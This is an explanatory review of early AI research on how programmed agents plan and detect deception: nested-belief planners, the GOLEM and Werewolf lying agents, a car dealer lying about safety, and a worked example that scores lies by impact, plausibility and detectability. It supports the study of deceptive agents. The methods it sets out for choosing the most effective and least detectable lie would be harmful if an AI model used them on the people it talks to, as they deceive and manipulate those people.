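# How early agent models planned deceptive dialogue and inferred it from a speaker's beliefs and motives

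## Nested beliefs and the assumption that speakers are sincere

Computational models of deception are programs, or logics meant for programs, in which one agent tries to change another agent's beliefs for the worse or tries to detect such an attempt. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have built them since the late 1970s, most of them between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. A program needs a description of what the recipient believes to plan a deceptive statement, and a description of what the speaker believes and wants to detect one. "Speaker" means any agent that makes a statement, typed or spoken, and "recipient" means the agent that receives it.

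Suppose Pratt asks Jones where the afternoon meeting is, and Jones says Room 4 when it is actually in Room 9. If Jones knows this and wants Pratt to miss the meeting, she is lying. If she is relying on last week's notice, she is mistaken. If Room 4 is a broom cupboard and they both know it, she is probably joking. Her answer is the same false statement in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing her beliefs and aims.

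| | Does Jones believe it is Room 4? | What does she want Pratt to believe? | What does she expect Pratt to think she believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | Room 4 | Room 4 |
| Mistake | Yes | Room 4 | Room 4 |
| Joke | No | Nothing new about the room | Not Room 4 |

What Pratt should do next depends on whether the speaker is lying or mistaken. Bridewell and Isaac point out in *Reasoning About Deceit* that a lie may call for a formal challenge, while a false belief calls for education.

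### Deception, lying and concealment

To deceive someone is to try to change that person's beliefs for the worse. Lying is deceiving by making a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, give the traditional definition as four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends to deceive that person. Jones's mistake does not meet the second condition, and her joke does not meet the fourth.

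None of the four conditions requires the statement to be false. Suppose Jones is sure that the meeting is in Room 9 but sends Pratt to Room 4 out of spite, not knowing that the organiser has moved the meeting there. Pratt arrives on time, but Jones has still lied, even though a definition of lying as "deliberately saying something false" would not cover her statement. Pratt's beliefs in fact improved, so "worse" has to mean worse in the speaker's judgement. Trpin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent but forecasts rain because he wants the golf course to himself. It will rain on about three such days in ten, and on the others he can say that forecasts are fallible. They therefore loosen the second condition so that the speaker need only think the statement more likely false than true.

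The philosopher Krauss proposed replacing the second condition with the damage that the speaker expects to do, measured as how much further the recipient's degree of belief ends up from the one the speaker considers right. Trpin and colleagues reject this with two counterexamples that they credit to Benton. In the first, Pratt is already certain of Room 4, so Jones cannot make his belief any worse by confirming it, yet she plainly lies. Keeping someone in error therefore has to count along with leading them into it. In the second, a speaker who is 80 per cent sure of something states it flatly to a listener who is just as sure. She can expect to leave the listener overconfident, but she has no wish to deceive anyone, so deception requires that the speaker intend the damage and not merely foresee it.

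A speaker can also deceive without lying. In an example from the same paper, someone who has eaten a whole cake admits to having eaten a piece of it. Jones could truthfully tell Pratt that the notice board gives Room 4, knowing that the board is out of date. He could also conceal the mistake by keeping quiet as he watches Pratt set off for the wrong room. A program that searches only for false statements would miss all three cases. Herzig (2014) formally defines lies, half-truths and withholding information separately, in a logic of belief, intention and communication.

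### What one agent believes about another

A nested belief is a belief about another agent's belief, such as "Jones believes that Pratt believes the meeting is in Room 4". Each further "believes that" adds a level, as in the last column of the table, which lists what Jones believes Pratt believes Jones believes. Newman (1986), in *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking*, illustrates this regress with the puppets Ernie and Bert. Ernie can think about Bert, about Bert thinking about Ernie, or about Bert thinking about Ernie thinking about Bert, and nothing in the situation determines where he should stop.

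*Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) counts the levels of nested belief that deception requires, with the agent's own belief as the first. An agent needs two levels to represent a disagreement. Jones needs three to lie successfully to Pratt, since she must believe one thing while believing that Pratt believes that she believes the opposite. Pratt needs four to believe that she has lied. Cohen and Perrault write belief as an operator on propositions, so that "Pratt BELIEVE P" is true when P holds in every possible world that Pratt's beliefs leave open. This makes Pratt an idealised reasoner who draws every consequence of his beliefs and never holds contradictory ones, which they admit is too strong. But it lets Jones represent that Pratt knows *whether* P, even if she doesn't know which way he believes, as "Pratt BELIEVE P or Pratt BELIEVE not-P", a possibility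 that someone keeping a secret must be able to consider.

Ordinary conversation seems to need few levels of nested belief. Lee and Wilks, in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, cite a study of dialogue corpora by Lee in which no exchange required more than two. Taylor and Carletta (1994), in *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue*, simulated a task in which two people hold slightly different maps and one describes a route to the other. Each agent stores what is on the maps, what the partner thinks is on them, and what the partner thinks the agent thinks is on them. The simulation fills in anything deeper by treating the deepest stored beliefs as common to both partners. This shortcut works because neither partner is hiding anything. A deceiver tries to make the deeper levels differ from the shallower ones, so Taylor and Carletta exempt secrecy and deception from their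 claim. In their example of two spies, Sergei tells Natasha that the secret weapon is in Dnepropetrovsk, and she decides that it really is there because he would only say so if he wanted her to think it was in Krasnoyarsk.

A program cannot observe another agent's beliefs directly, so it has to assume some of them. Belief ascription means assigning beliefs to another agent, usually one's own, unless there is evidence against doing so. Lee and Wilks state this as the default rule of ViewGen, a program that models the beliefs of dialogue partners. For example, an agent that believes the world is round assumes that everyone else does too, unless it has evidence that someone thinks the world is flat. Stereotypes supply more specialised beliefs, such as medical knowledge for anyone known to be a doctor. Lee and Wilks do not let a program assume by default that others share its goals, so it has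 to infer their goals from a stereotype or from their actions.

Assuming by default that others share one's beliefs works against a deceiver. If Jones ascribes her own belief about Room 9 to Pratt, she has no reason to lie to him. She needs evidence that he does not share it, and his question happens to provide some. Pratt has the harder task, because Jones's goal would reveal the lie, but it is the part of his model of her that ascription fills in least reliably.

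### Statements as steps in a plan

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people do things by speaking, such as requesting, warning, promising and asserting. John Searle later listed conditions for each of these speech acts, including a sincerity condition, which for an assertion is that the speaker believes it. Cohen and Perrault turned these lists into the operators of a planning program. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action applies, and its effects, which hold afterwards. For example, an operator for moving from one place to another has the precondition of being at the first place and the effect of being at the second. A planner starts from the goal, picks an operator whose effect is that goal, and treats any unmet precondition as a new goal.

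If Jones wants Pratt to believe that the meeting is in Room 4, the plan runs backwards like this:

1. The goal is that Pratt believes it. The operator CONVINCE has this effect, on the precondition that Pratt believes that Jones believes it.
2. The operator INFORM has the effect that Pratt believes that Jones believes it, on the precondition that Jones believes it.
3. Jones checks the last precondition against her own beliefs.

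Jones passes the check and speaks if she is sincere, but if she is lying she fails it, which makes her INFORM a misapplied operator in Cohen and Perrault's terms. Their planning rules allow a planner to adopt an unmet precondition as a goal, so a program that followed them exactly might try to acquire the false belief itself before passing it on. But a liar needs only the effect of INFORM, which concerns Pratt's mind alone and comes about whether or not the precondition held in Jones's.

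CONVINCE is the weak step, as its inventors recognized. They say that getting Pratt to see that Jones believes something may be necessary for persuading him but is clearly not sufficient, and that a better version would also require her reasons. In a footnote, they describe an odd result of this simplicity. If Jones lies to Pratt and Pratt signals that he is convinced, Jones now believes that Pratt believes the lie, and she can use the same operator to become convinced of it herself.

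Lee and Wilks's "inform" act requires that the speaker believe P and have the goal that the recipient believe P. They derive the act's effects by ascription instead of listing them. When a speaker tells Pratt that the coffee is on the stove, he ascribes to her the belief that it is there and the goal that he believe it. She ascribes to Pratt the belief that both preconditions hold. Pratt comes to believe that the coffee is on the stove only through a separate mental act, which requires that he hold no contrary belief and consider the speaker trustworthy.

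### Why dialogue systems assumed sincerity

Pratt's first step there, from "she said it" to "she believes it", rests on the sincerity assumption, which is that agents say only what they believe. This treats a norm from the philosopher Paul Grice as a fact. Grice held that conversation depends on cooperation and derived several maxims from this, including that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. In *No Grice*, Nijholt describes how attractive the maxims were to people building dialogue systems. Programs already had trouble understanding short commands, and since the 1970s most researchers have modelled conversation as partners maintaining a shared stock of information.

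A program cannot observe a user's beliefs, and statements are nearly all the evidence it gets. If it assumes that speakers are sincere, it can infer a belief from each statement with no further reasoning, and it can infer beliefs from other speech acts too. Cohen and Perrault note that someone who hears "ask Tom to tell me where the key is" may conclude that the speaker thinks Tom knows. They restricted their theory to conversations in which people cooperate on a practical task, such as buying something, where the inference is reasonable. Nijholt lists cases where it is not: a sales agent working for a shop, a bidder in an auction who hides the price she would pay, and a teacher who pretends not to understand. De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003), in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, explicitly challenged the sincerity assumption and built Mouth of Truth, a simulator of deceptive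 strategies.

Making the program less trusting is not enough to fix the problem. In Lee and Wilks's scheme, trust matters only at the second step, when Pratt decides whether to adopt Jones's belief as his own. If he distrusts her, he will not go to Room 4. But unless he already has evidence about what she believes, he has by then recorded that she believes the meeting is there, so he will treat her as misinformed and expect her to go to the wrong room herself.

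Rose (1985), in *Toward a Unified Model of Deception*, worked through a worse failure, starting from the Wise Man Problem, a standard test for logics of belief. A king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three advisors, tells them that at least one dot is white, and asks each in turn for his own colour. The first two say they do not know, and the third correctly answers "white". He reasons that if his dot were black, the second advisor would have known his own was white, since otherwise the first would have seen two black dots and known his own colour. Each step of this reasoning assumes that the advisors say what they believe.

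In Rose's variant, the king replaces the first two advisors with deceivers and paints the dots white, black and white. The first man says "white" and the second says "black". The third reasons, as before, that the first man could be sure of his colour only if he saw two black dots, and concludes that his own dot is black. He says so, and the king banishes him. The first man actually saw one black dot and one white, and neither he nor the second man knew his own colour. Yet both named their colours correctly, as the third man could see. They deceived him by pretending to know, so checking their answers against the dots would not have exposed the deception.

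To fix this, Rose replaces the rule that records every answer as the speaker's belief with six conditional rules, three for speakers the recipient thinks are honest and three for speakers he thinks are lying. The third man can then reach the right answer. Either the first man was honest and my dot is black, he reasons, or the first man lied and my dot is white. If the first man was honest, the second man, who believes everybody, would have seen my black dot, heard "white" and concluded that his own dot was black. Since he always lies, he would not then have said "black", but he did. So the first man lied, and my dot is white. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on everyone knowing that the second man always lies and always trusts others. Without that information, the third man could not tell which of the two possibilities was true.

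Few speakers lie so regularly, which is one reason some later models use probabilities. A belief network is a graph of propositions linked by conditional probabilities, which a program uses to compute how learning whether one proposition is true changes the probabilities of the others. If the network links "Jones believes it" to "Jones says it", the sincerity assumption is a single entry, a probability of zero that she says it when she does not believe it. Gmytrasiewicz (2020) includes the speaker's sincerity as one of the probabilities in the recipient's calculation, so the same message can count for less when it comes from a suspected prankster.

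### Origins in the study of stories

People who studied stories could not assume sincerity, because characters often deceive one another. Bruce and Newman (1978), in *Interacting Plans*, developed a notation for each character's plans and beliefs about the other's plans. Bruce (1979), in *Analysis of Interacting Plans as a Guide to the Understanding of Story*, applied it to a children's tale. A fox who wants to eat a rooster invites him down from a tree for breakfast. The rooster accepts, asks whether his friend may come too, and sends the fox to wake the friend, a dog, in the hollow trunk below.

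Bruce calls the breakfast a virtual plan, one that a character wants another to believe in but does not intend to carry out. Much of a virtual plan can be real. The fox does want the rooster to leave the tree, and he builds the rest of the invitation around that step to make it look less dangerous. Bruce adds that a virtual plan must resemble ordinary social life as closely as possible to work. The fox achieves most of this resemblance with little effort, because everyone knows how an invitation to breakfast goes. The rooster replies with a double deception by pretending to be deceived. To diagram this, Bruce has to separate the rooster's real plan from his pretended one, separate the fox's two plans as the rooster sees them, and show all four alongside the beliefs that the two animals really share.

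Cohen and Perrault followed in 1979 with their operators, treating lying as a side issue. Taylor and Whitehill made it their subject in *A Belief Representation for Understanding Deception* (1981). Lee and Wilks later cited their work as an example of an approach that avoids defining axioms for mutual belief, in which each partner believes that the other believes, and so on without end.

By the time of Taylor's *Intent to Deceive* (1984), interest had moved from understanding deceptions to constructing them. Taylor defines deceptions as plans whose intentions the deceiver deliberately withholds so that the other side cannot plan against them. In his example, John and Mary want to watch different television programmes on the only set. If John threatens Mary, she can tell their mother, so he reduces his goal to getting her away from the set. He looks for something she would enjoy more and mentions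 that he has seen several girls on their way to the theatre to see Robert Redford. Taylor lists eight ways of shifting the goal and five ways of making the false part believable, which gives forty combinations for any situation, though he concedes that usually only a few are acceptable. A program to generate them was still being written. He expected plans with more steps to hide more, because each added step makes the link between what Mary hears and what John wants less direct.

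## Planning a deception with explicit rules about other agents' beliefs

To plan a deception, a program has to predict what the recipient will conclude from each thing it could say, and what the recipient will then do. Taylor left that prediction to a person, who had to pick the few workable combinations out of forty. Later planners make the prediction themselves, using explicit rules of the form "if the recipient believes this, it will conclude that". They differ mostly in how much of the recipient's mind they represent, especially in whether they represent what the recipient thinks of the speaker.

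### Obtaining help by deception

*Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) studies how an agent can get help by deception. GOLEM is a simulated blocks world, a toy setting long used in AI to test planning programs. Its agents want to build different structures from the same blocks, so one agent's tower may use up a block that another needs for its wall. An agent can move blocks itself or ask others for help. Agents differ in what they can do, how readily they hand tasks to others, and how readily they take on others' goals.

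Falcone and Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, report on the workshop where the three presented their work, and Dias, Aylett and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Deceivers*, discuss the work as a forerunner of their own planner. Neither summary follows one deception from start to finish, but a made-up case shows how the parts they list fit together. Suppose Jones is building a tower and Pratt is building a wall, and each needs the only long block. Only Pratt can lift it, and he is willing to help agents who cannot do a job themselves, as long as this does not get in the way of his wall.

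1. Jones wants the long block on her tower. None of her own actions can put it there, so she looks for an agent who can.
2. She consults her image of Pratt, which records that he can lift the block, that he wants it for his wall, and when he is willing to help.
3. She predicts how he would answer an honest request. He would see that her tower costs him the block, and refuse.
4. She looks for a belief that would make him willing. If he thought she was only clearing the floor so that they could both build, her request would seem to cost him nothing.
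5. She tells him that she is clearing the floor and asks him to put the long block on the pile beside her, which is her half-built tower. He believes her and lifts the block.

The lie changes one of Pratt's beliefs, and his own rule for helping then leads him to do what Jones wants. Jones lied about her goal, but GOLEM agents can also deceive others about their own abilities or personality. If Jones could lift the block but wanted to avoid the effort, she could claim to be too weak. If Pratt helped only agents who return favours, she could pretend to be one.

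Falcone and Firozabadi list other forms of deception in GOLEM. Agents see different parts of the world, so Jones can misdescribe a part that Pratt cannot see. She can deceive him passively, by not correcting a false belief he already holds. She can also bluff, which means communicating through behaviour, for instance by straining at a block she could easily lift. The list also includes accidental deception, which can happen because agents do not know all the effects of their actions. GOLEM agents deceive only as a means to another goal, when their building plans or social goals conflict with another agent's.

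According to Dias and colleagues, these agents cannot lie about the requests they have made or plan to make. Such a lie would require reasoning about how others reason, which GOLEM agents do not do. Dias and colleagues give no example, but the tower scenario can be extended to provide one. Suppose Jones has asked a third agent, Carter, for a flagpole, and Pratt wants to know whether she has asked Carter for anything. A flagpole is no use for clearing a floor, so her request would reveal what she is really building. To see that she should deny it, Jones has to work out what Pratt would infer about her plans, so her image of Pratt must include Pratt's image of her. Feigning a goal is simpler, because she can treat "Jones wants to clear the floor" as one more fact for Pratt to believe, like a fact about a block.

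Dias and colleagues count levels from the first belief that an agent ascribes to someone else. With one level, Jones represents what Pratt believes, and with two she also represents what he thinks she believes. Their count is one lower than Cohen and Perrault's, so the three levels that Cohen and Perrault required for a successful lie are two by this count. GOLEM agents lie with only one level, which can work only if the recipient stores what he hears as fact without first checking whether the speaker believes it.

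### A tree of models

Dias and colleagues wrote their planner for characters in a computer game. Each character has a knowledge base of its beliefs and a model of every other character. Each model contains its own knowledge base and further models of other characters, so together they form a tree. For example, Jones's model of Pratt contains the models Jones thinks Pratt has of Jones and Carter.

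The tree grows quickly with each added level, and faster still when there are more agents. With three agents and two levels, each agent needs a model of each of the other two, and each of those contains two more, which makes six. A third level brings the total to 14, and a fourth to 30. By the same arithmetic, each of five agents needs 20 models at two levels and 84 at three. Dias and colleagues stop at two levels because every extra model slows the program and because people also find deeper nesting laborious.

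When something happens, the program works out which models to change. It normally assumes that everyone in the same place, or within a set distance, perceived the event. Special rules cover exceptions such as a whisper, which only one listener hears. The program then works down the tree, updating a model only if the agent it represents perceived the event and the agent one step up the tree could see that agent. Suppose the organiser calls out "Room 9" in a corridor. Pratt and Carter both hear it, but Pratt has not noticed Carter. Jones adds the room number to her models of Pratt and Carter, but not to her model of what Pratt thinks Carter knows. She can therefore predict that Pratt will think Carter still needs to be told the number.

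The program then runs the same inference rules inside every model in the tree, on the assumption that other agents reason with the same rules as the agent modelling them. If Jones would suspect someone on certain evidence, her model of Pratt will include the same suspicion once it contains that evidence. Dias and colleagues left goals and planning out of the models to keep them simple, so Jones can simulate what Pratt will conclude but not what he will plan.

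The planner works backwards from a goal, as Cohen and Perrault's program does, but any goal, precondition or effect can begin with a list of names that picks out a model in the tree. In Jones's planner, `Pratt:Suspects(Carter)` means that Pratt suspects Carter, and `Pratt:Jones:Suspects(Carter)` means that Pratt thinks Jones suspects Carter. The planner treats a change in someone's beliefs much like a change in a block's position. It looks for an action or inference rule that has the needed effect on the right model, and the names must match in order. An asterisk stands for everyone, so an effect on `Pratt:*` would also satisfy a goal about `Pratt:Jones`.

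### The Werewolf experiment

Dias and colleagues tested the planner in a simplified version of the party game Werewolf, which they were developing to teach children aged 9 to 11 about conflict between groups. There are five players, one werewolf and four victims, and the victims do not know who the werewolf is. In each round every player accuses someone, and the group then expels the player it agrees on, who reveals his true identity. The werewolf wins by surviving until only one victim is left. The victims decide whom to suspect with five rules, which the werewolf also knows:

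- I suspect anyone who stands accused by a player I do not suspect.
- I stop suspecting a player who accuses someone I suspect.
- I suspect anyone who accused a victim whom the group expelled in the previous round.
- A player who accuses someone suspects that person.
- A player suspects whoever accuses him.

Suppose the werewolf wants Pratt to suspect Carter. By the first rule in the list, Pratt will suspect Carter if someone Pratt does not suspect accuses him. The werewolf checks its model of Pratt, finds that Pratt does not suspect the werewolf, and accuses Carter. Unlike Cohen and Perrault's INFORM, the accusation does not require the speaker to believe it.

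Dias and colleagues compared two werewolves. The one-level werewolf tried to eliminate victims who suspected it and to turn victims against players whom nobody had yet accused. The two-level werewolf "laid low", as human players often do. It accused players whom other victims were already accusing, so that each victim would think the werewolf shared his suspicions. The victims were one-level agents in both versions.

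Each version ran ten times. The one-level werewolf never reached the last round, while the two-level werewolf won two games and lasted 0.6 turns longer on average. This is weak evidence that the two-level version is better, because if the two were equally good and won two of the twenty games between them, both wins would go to the two-level version by chance about one time in four. *Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013), a two-page account of the same simulations, more cautiously calls these initial results.

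The werewolves in the experiment also differed in both strategy and number of levels, so the games don't separate the effects of the two. Laying low may not need the second level. Under one of the victims' rules, a victim stops suspecting a player who accuses someone the victim suspects. A one-level werewolf could find that rule in its model of Pratt, adopt the goal that Pratt not suspect it, and join his accusation without representing what Pratt thinks the werewolf believes. The games are therefore stronger evidence that agreeing with the recipient is a good strategy than that a liar needs two levels to find it.

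Lying low works because the rules give other players little reason to suspect the werewolf. A werewolf who joins an existing accusation says what the recipient already believes. If the group then expels an innocent player, everyone who accused him comes under suspicion, but the werewolf is only one of several. When a werewolf starts a new accusation, the person it names becomes suspicious of it, and there are no other accusers to share that suspicion.

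Dias and colleagues then asked people to judge the two liars. They recruited 60 participants online, 34 men and 26 women, nearly all aged 19 to 25, and randomly assigned each of them to watch a video of one version. The participants tried to work out who was lying and then rated statements about the game from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree). Dias and colleagues compared the ratings with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses the rank order of the scores. The two-level version scored higher on all of these:

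| What participants rated | p | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|
| The game is interesting | < 0.05 | 0.26 |
| I would play a game like this | < 0.05 | 0.29 |
| The liar is affected by others' actions | < 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Players are easily deceived | < 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Players behaved in a predictable way | < 0.001 | 0.5 |
| How well the liar played, and its intelligence | < 0.001 | 0.5 |
| The liar managed to deceive the other players | < 0.001 | 0.52 |

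Participants also thought it was harder to win as a victim (p < 0.05) and easier to win as the werewolf in the two-level version. The paper gives p < 0.5 for the werewolf result, probably a misprint for 0.05. Dias and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests, although there were at least 21 statements. The results at p < 0.001 would still be significant after a correction, but those at p < 0.05 might not be.

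More seriously, each group saw only one game. Dias and colleagues chose the best run of each version, so one video came from a werewolf that could win and the other from one that lost every time. People who watch a liar win will probably say that it deceived the other players, whatever planner it used. The participants also only watched the game and did not play it. Dias and colleagues report how clever the participants found the liar, but not how many identified it.

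### Estimating the chance of success

The werewolf knows exactly how its victims reason, but a speaker outside a game rarely knows this about a listener. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) let the speaker be unsure whether its model of the recipient is correct. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In their example, Ivan, the recipient, asks a car dealer named Donald whether a BMW is safe. Donald believes that it is not, but he wants Ivan to conclude that he should buy it. He also believes that Ivan follows the rule "if a car is safe, buy it".

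Donald tries out each answer on his model of Ivan. If he adds "not safe" to the model, nothing follows about buying. If he adds "safe", the model concludes that Ivan should buy the car, so this is the deceptive answer. Donald then estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

estimated success = Ivan's trust in Donald × Donald's communicative skill × Donald's confidence in his model of Ivan

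All three are 0.8 in the example, so the estimate is about 0.51. A reckless speaker lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. Donald is reckless, so he says that the car is safe. If he were cautious, he would tell the truth. Ivan also has a threshold for trust, which is 0.25 if he is credulous and 0.75 if he is sceptical. He is sceptical, but his trust is 0.8, so he believes Donald and decides to buy.

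If Ivan's trust falls short of his threshold, he believes the opposite of what he hears. This gives four outcomes:

| | Ivan trusts Donald | Ivan distrusts Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Donald says "safe" (a lie) | Ivan wrongly decides to buy | Ivan correctly believes that the car is unsafe |
| Donald says "not safe" (the truth) | Ivan correctly believes that the car is unsafe | Ivan wrongly decides to buy |

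Sarkadi and colleagues call the bottom right outcome unintended deception and consider it their most important result. In their example, a cautious Donald meets a sceptical Ivan, whose trust is only 0.4. With skill and confidence still at 0.8, the estimate is 0.26, so Donald decides that lying is too risky and tells the truth. Ivan does not believe him, concludes that the car is safe and buys it. A reckless Donald would have lied at 0.26, and Ivan, distrusting him, would have reached the truth. They infer that scepticism can harm the recipient and give deceivers an unearned reward.

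This result depends on how Ivan responds to distrust. If he remained undecided about the car when he distrusted the dealer, an honest answer could not mislead him. Instead, when he distrusts an answer, he stores its opposite with Donald as the source. Another rule lets him infer that a source believes whatever he has stored under its name. He therefore always takes a speaker he distrusts for a liar. Such a speaker may also be mistaken or guessing, but Ivan's program has no category for these cases. Lee and Wilks's distrustful recipient makes the reverse error and takes a liar to be misinformed.

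Donald cannot exploit Ivan's scepticism on purpose. When he tries out an answer on his model of Ivan, he always assumes that Ivan will believe it, and only afterwards lowers the estimate to allow for distrust. Unlike Sergei, who told Natasha where the weapon really was, Donald never considers that the truth might deceive a sceptic. Sarkadi and colleagues say that this would take deeper nesting than their agents have.

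The formula for success multiplies Ivan's trust by Donald's communicative skill, so Donald never overestimates that trust, and the less skilled he is, the more he underestimates it. This is odd because Sarkadi and colleagues describe skill as the ability to read the recipient's trust, and a poor reader ought to overestimate it about as often as he underestimates it. If a cautious Donald lies, Ivan's trust must be at least 0.75, so even a sceptic believes him. A lie fails only when a reckless speaker meets a sceptic whose trust is between 0.25 and 0.75. These outcomes follow from the definitions, and Sarkadi and colleagues did not test them on people. They also set the values for trust, skill and confidence by hand and leave it to others to work out how to calculate them.

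### When the speaker misjudges the recipient

Sadighi Firozabadi and Jones defined deceitful action at the workshop where the GOLEM researchers presented their work. As Falcone and Firozabadi report the definition, the speaker does not believe P, makes the recipient aware of a message, and believes that the recipient will treat this message as sufficient evidence for P. The deception fails if the speaker is wrong about how the recipient will treat the message.

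In GOLEM, Jones also has to be right about why Pratt helps. If Pratt actually helps only agents who have helped him before, he may believe that Jones is clearing the floor and still leave the block where it is. Jones has then deceived him but gained nothing. The same can happen to Donald if Ivan cares more about price than safety. Donald's confidence in his model of Ivan is meant to cover such errors, but it is a single number for the whole model. It can make Donald more hesitant, but he would need a probability for each belief to identify which of Ivan's beliefs he has probably got wrong.

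In the game, the werewolf correctly assumes that others reason as it does, because Dias and colleagues gave the victims the same rules. The assumption is riskier with human recipients. Sarkadi and colleagues also assume a rational recipient, and contrast their approach with a "lying machine" that Clark designed in 2010. Clark's machine builds persuasive but faulty arguments around fallacies that people are known to commit, and Clark tested it on human participants. A planner that simulates a recipient who reasons correctly would never try such an argument, because the simulated recipient would reject it.

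The werewolf would have even more trouble with a recipient who has plans of his own. It simulates the victims' inferences but not their goals, so it could not foresee a victim accusing an innocent player just to see who joins in. Bruce's rooster, who only pretended to accept the fox's invitation, would have fooled it for the same reason. For future work, Dias and colleagues propose simulating other agents' planning and running matches between one-level werewolves and two-level victims.

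Sarkadi and colleagues' model requires that Ivan not already have a view on the conclusion Donald wants him to reach. If he did, he would have to choose between what he believes and what he has just heard, and Donald would have to predict that choice. Sarkadi and colleagues consider the requirement strong, and many recipients would not meet it. Pratt, for example, may have read the notice about the meeting before he asks Jones where it is.

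A failed deception can also affect what happens next. *Towards deception in agents* (2003) describes a test-bed in which some agents have mood swings when deceived, others hardly react, and agents' trustworthiness affects how well the whole group performs. Donald's calculation covers only one answer, so it leaves out the customers he might lose if Ivan finds out. He also does not revise his model of Ivan after a failed lie. Sarkadi and colleagues cite a battleships program, described by Lambert in 1987, in which the programmer had to improve the computer's deceptions after a human beat it.

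## Choosing what to say from a probabilistic model of the recipient

Most beliefs vary in strength, but the Werewolf and BMW examples treat a victim's suspicion of a player and Ivan's belief that the car is safe as either present or absent. A speaker who knows how strongly a listener holds each belief can look for the statement that will shift him furthest. De Rosis and colleagues designed Mouth of Truth to choose such statements. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief network, or graph of linked probabilities. Two of the four designers, Carofiglio and de Rosis, had already written about the subject in *Exploiting Uncertainty and Incomplete Knowledge in Deceptive Argumentation* (2001).

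### Lying about something connected

The speaker in Mouth of Truth tries to convince the recipient that one of their beliefs, the target belief, is false. As Dias and colleagues explain, the network lets the speaker lie about something connected to the target instead of the target itself. If the target is "it rained", the speaker can claim that the floor outside is dry. Rain usually leaves a floor wet, so a recipient who accepts the claim becomes less sure that it rained. Cohen and Perrault's planner could not find this indirect lie, because it could make someone believe something only by asserting it.

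De Rosis and colleagues use several criteria to tell forms of deception apart. The central one is impact, which is how far a statement, if accepted, moves the target belief. A speaker who looked only at impact would always contradict the target outright, and the recipient might not believe it. The speaker therefore has to consider what the recipient requires before believing a statement, and the paper discusses three such requirements:

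- Plausibility is how well the statement fits what the recipient already believes.
- Source informativity concerns the speaker, and most naturally means how well placed the speaker is to know.
- Safety is how unlikely it is that the recipient can find the statement out as false.

These criteria are hard to satisfy together. A statement will seldom change the recipient's mind much if it fits everything he believes, and one that would is often easy for him to check.

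### An illustration: rain on the terrace

The numbers and scoring rules in this example are invented, and the rules are not those of Mouth of Truth. Pratt left some cushions on the terrace and asked Jones to bring them in if it rained. It rained, and she forgot. The sky has since cleared, but the terrace floor is still wet. Pratt has been working with the blinds down and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it rained. Jones wants him to disbelieve it until the cushions are dry.

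Pratt's network has two links. He thinks the floor is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it did not, and that the sky is clear with probability 0.3 if it rained and 0.8 if it did not. Jones can work out what "the floor is dry" would do to him:

1. Pratt gives rain and a dry floor together a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
2. He gives no rain and a dry floor together a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
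3. His probability for a dry floor is the sum, 0.42, which measures the plausibility of the statement.
4. If he accepts it, his new probability for rain is 0.06 / 0.42, or 0.143.

The same steps give the figures for her other two candidates. The safety scores are guesses about how likely she is to get away with each statement. Any trace of rain, such as a dripping gutter or a neighbour's wet coat, could expose the flat denial, while only the floor itself directly contradicts the claim about the floor. Pratt cannot refute the remark about the sky, because it is true.

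| Statement | Plausibility | Belief in rain if accepted | Impact | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It did not rain" (false) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| "The floor is dry" (false) | 0.42 | 0.143 | 0.457 | 0.7 |
| "The sky is clear" (true) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.0 |

Jones could give each criterion a weight, multiply and add. Her best choice then depends on the weights:

| Weight on impact / plausibility / safety | "It did not rain" | "The floor is dry" | "The sky is clear" | Best choice |
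|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 0.370 | Deny the rain |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.448 | Mention the sky |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.478 | 0.342 | Deny the rain |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.495 | Lie about the floor |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.539 | 0.648 | Mention the sky |

If safety has no weight, the lie about the floor is never the best choice, however impact and plausibility are weighted. It has 0.143 less impact than the flat denial and is only 0.02 more plausible. A speaker who values plausibility enough to accept that trade will do better still with the sky. Jones has a reason to lie about the floor only if she considers what Pratt might find out.

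Adding up weighted scores has a serious flaw, though, because a statement can score highly without affecting the belief the speaker wants to change. If it is Tuesday and Pratt knows it, saying "Today is Tuesday" has no impact on Pratt's belief in rain, but its plausibility and safety are both 1. With the weights in the last row of the table, it scores 0.8, more than any of the three statements about the weather. A speaker who followed this rule with these weights would therefore change the subject to avoid being caught.

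Multiplying the criteria avoids this, since a statement with no impact then scores zero. The product also has a simple meaning if Pratt's chance of accepting a statement equals its plausibility, and if rejecting it leaves his belief in rain where it was. Impact times plausibility is then the average drop in his belief. It comes to 0.24 for the denial, 0.192 for the floor and 0.12 for the sky. Multiplying by safety as well leaves only the drop that Jones can expect to last:

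| Statement | Average drop | Average drop that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "It did not rain" | 0.24 | 0.072 |
| "The floor is dry" | 0.192 | 0.134 |
| "The sky is clear" | 0.12 | 0.12 |

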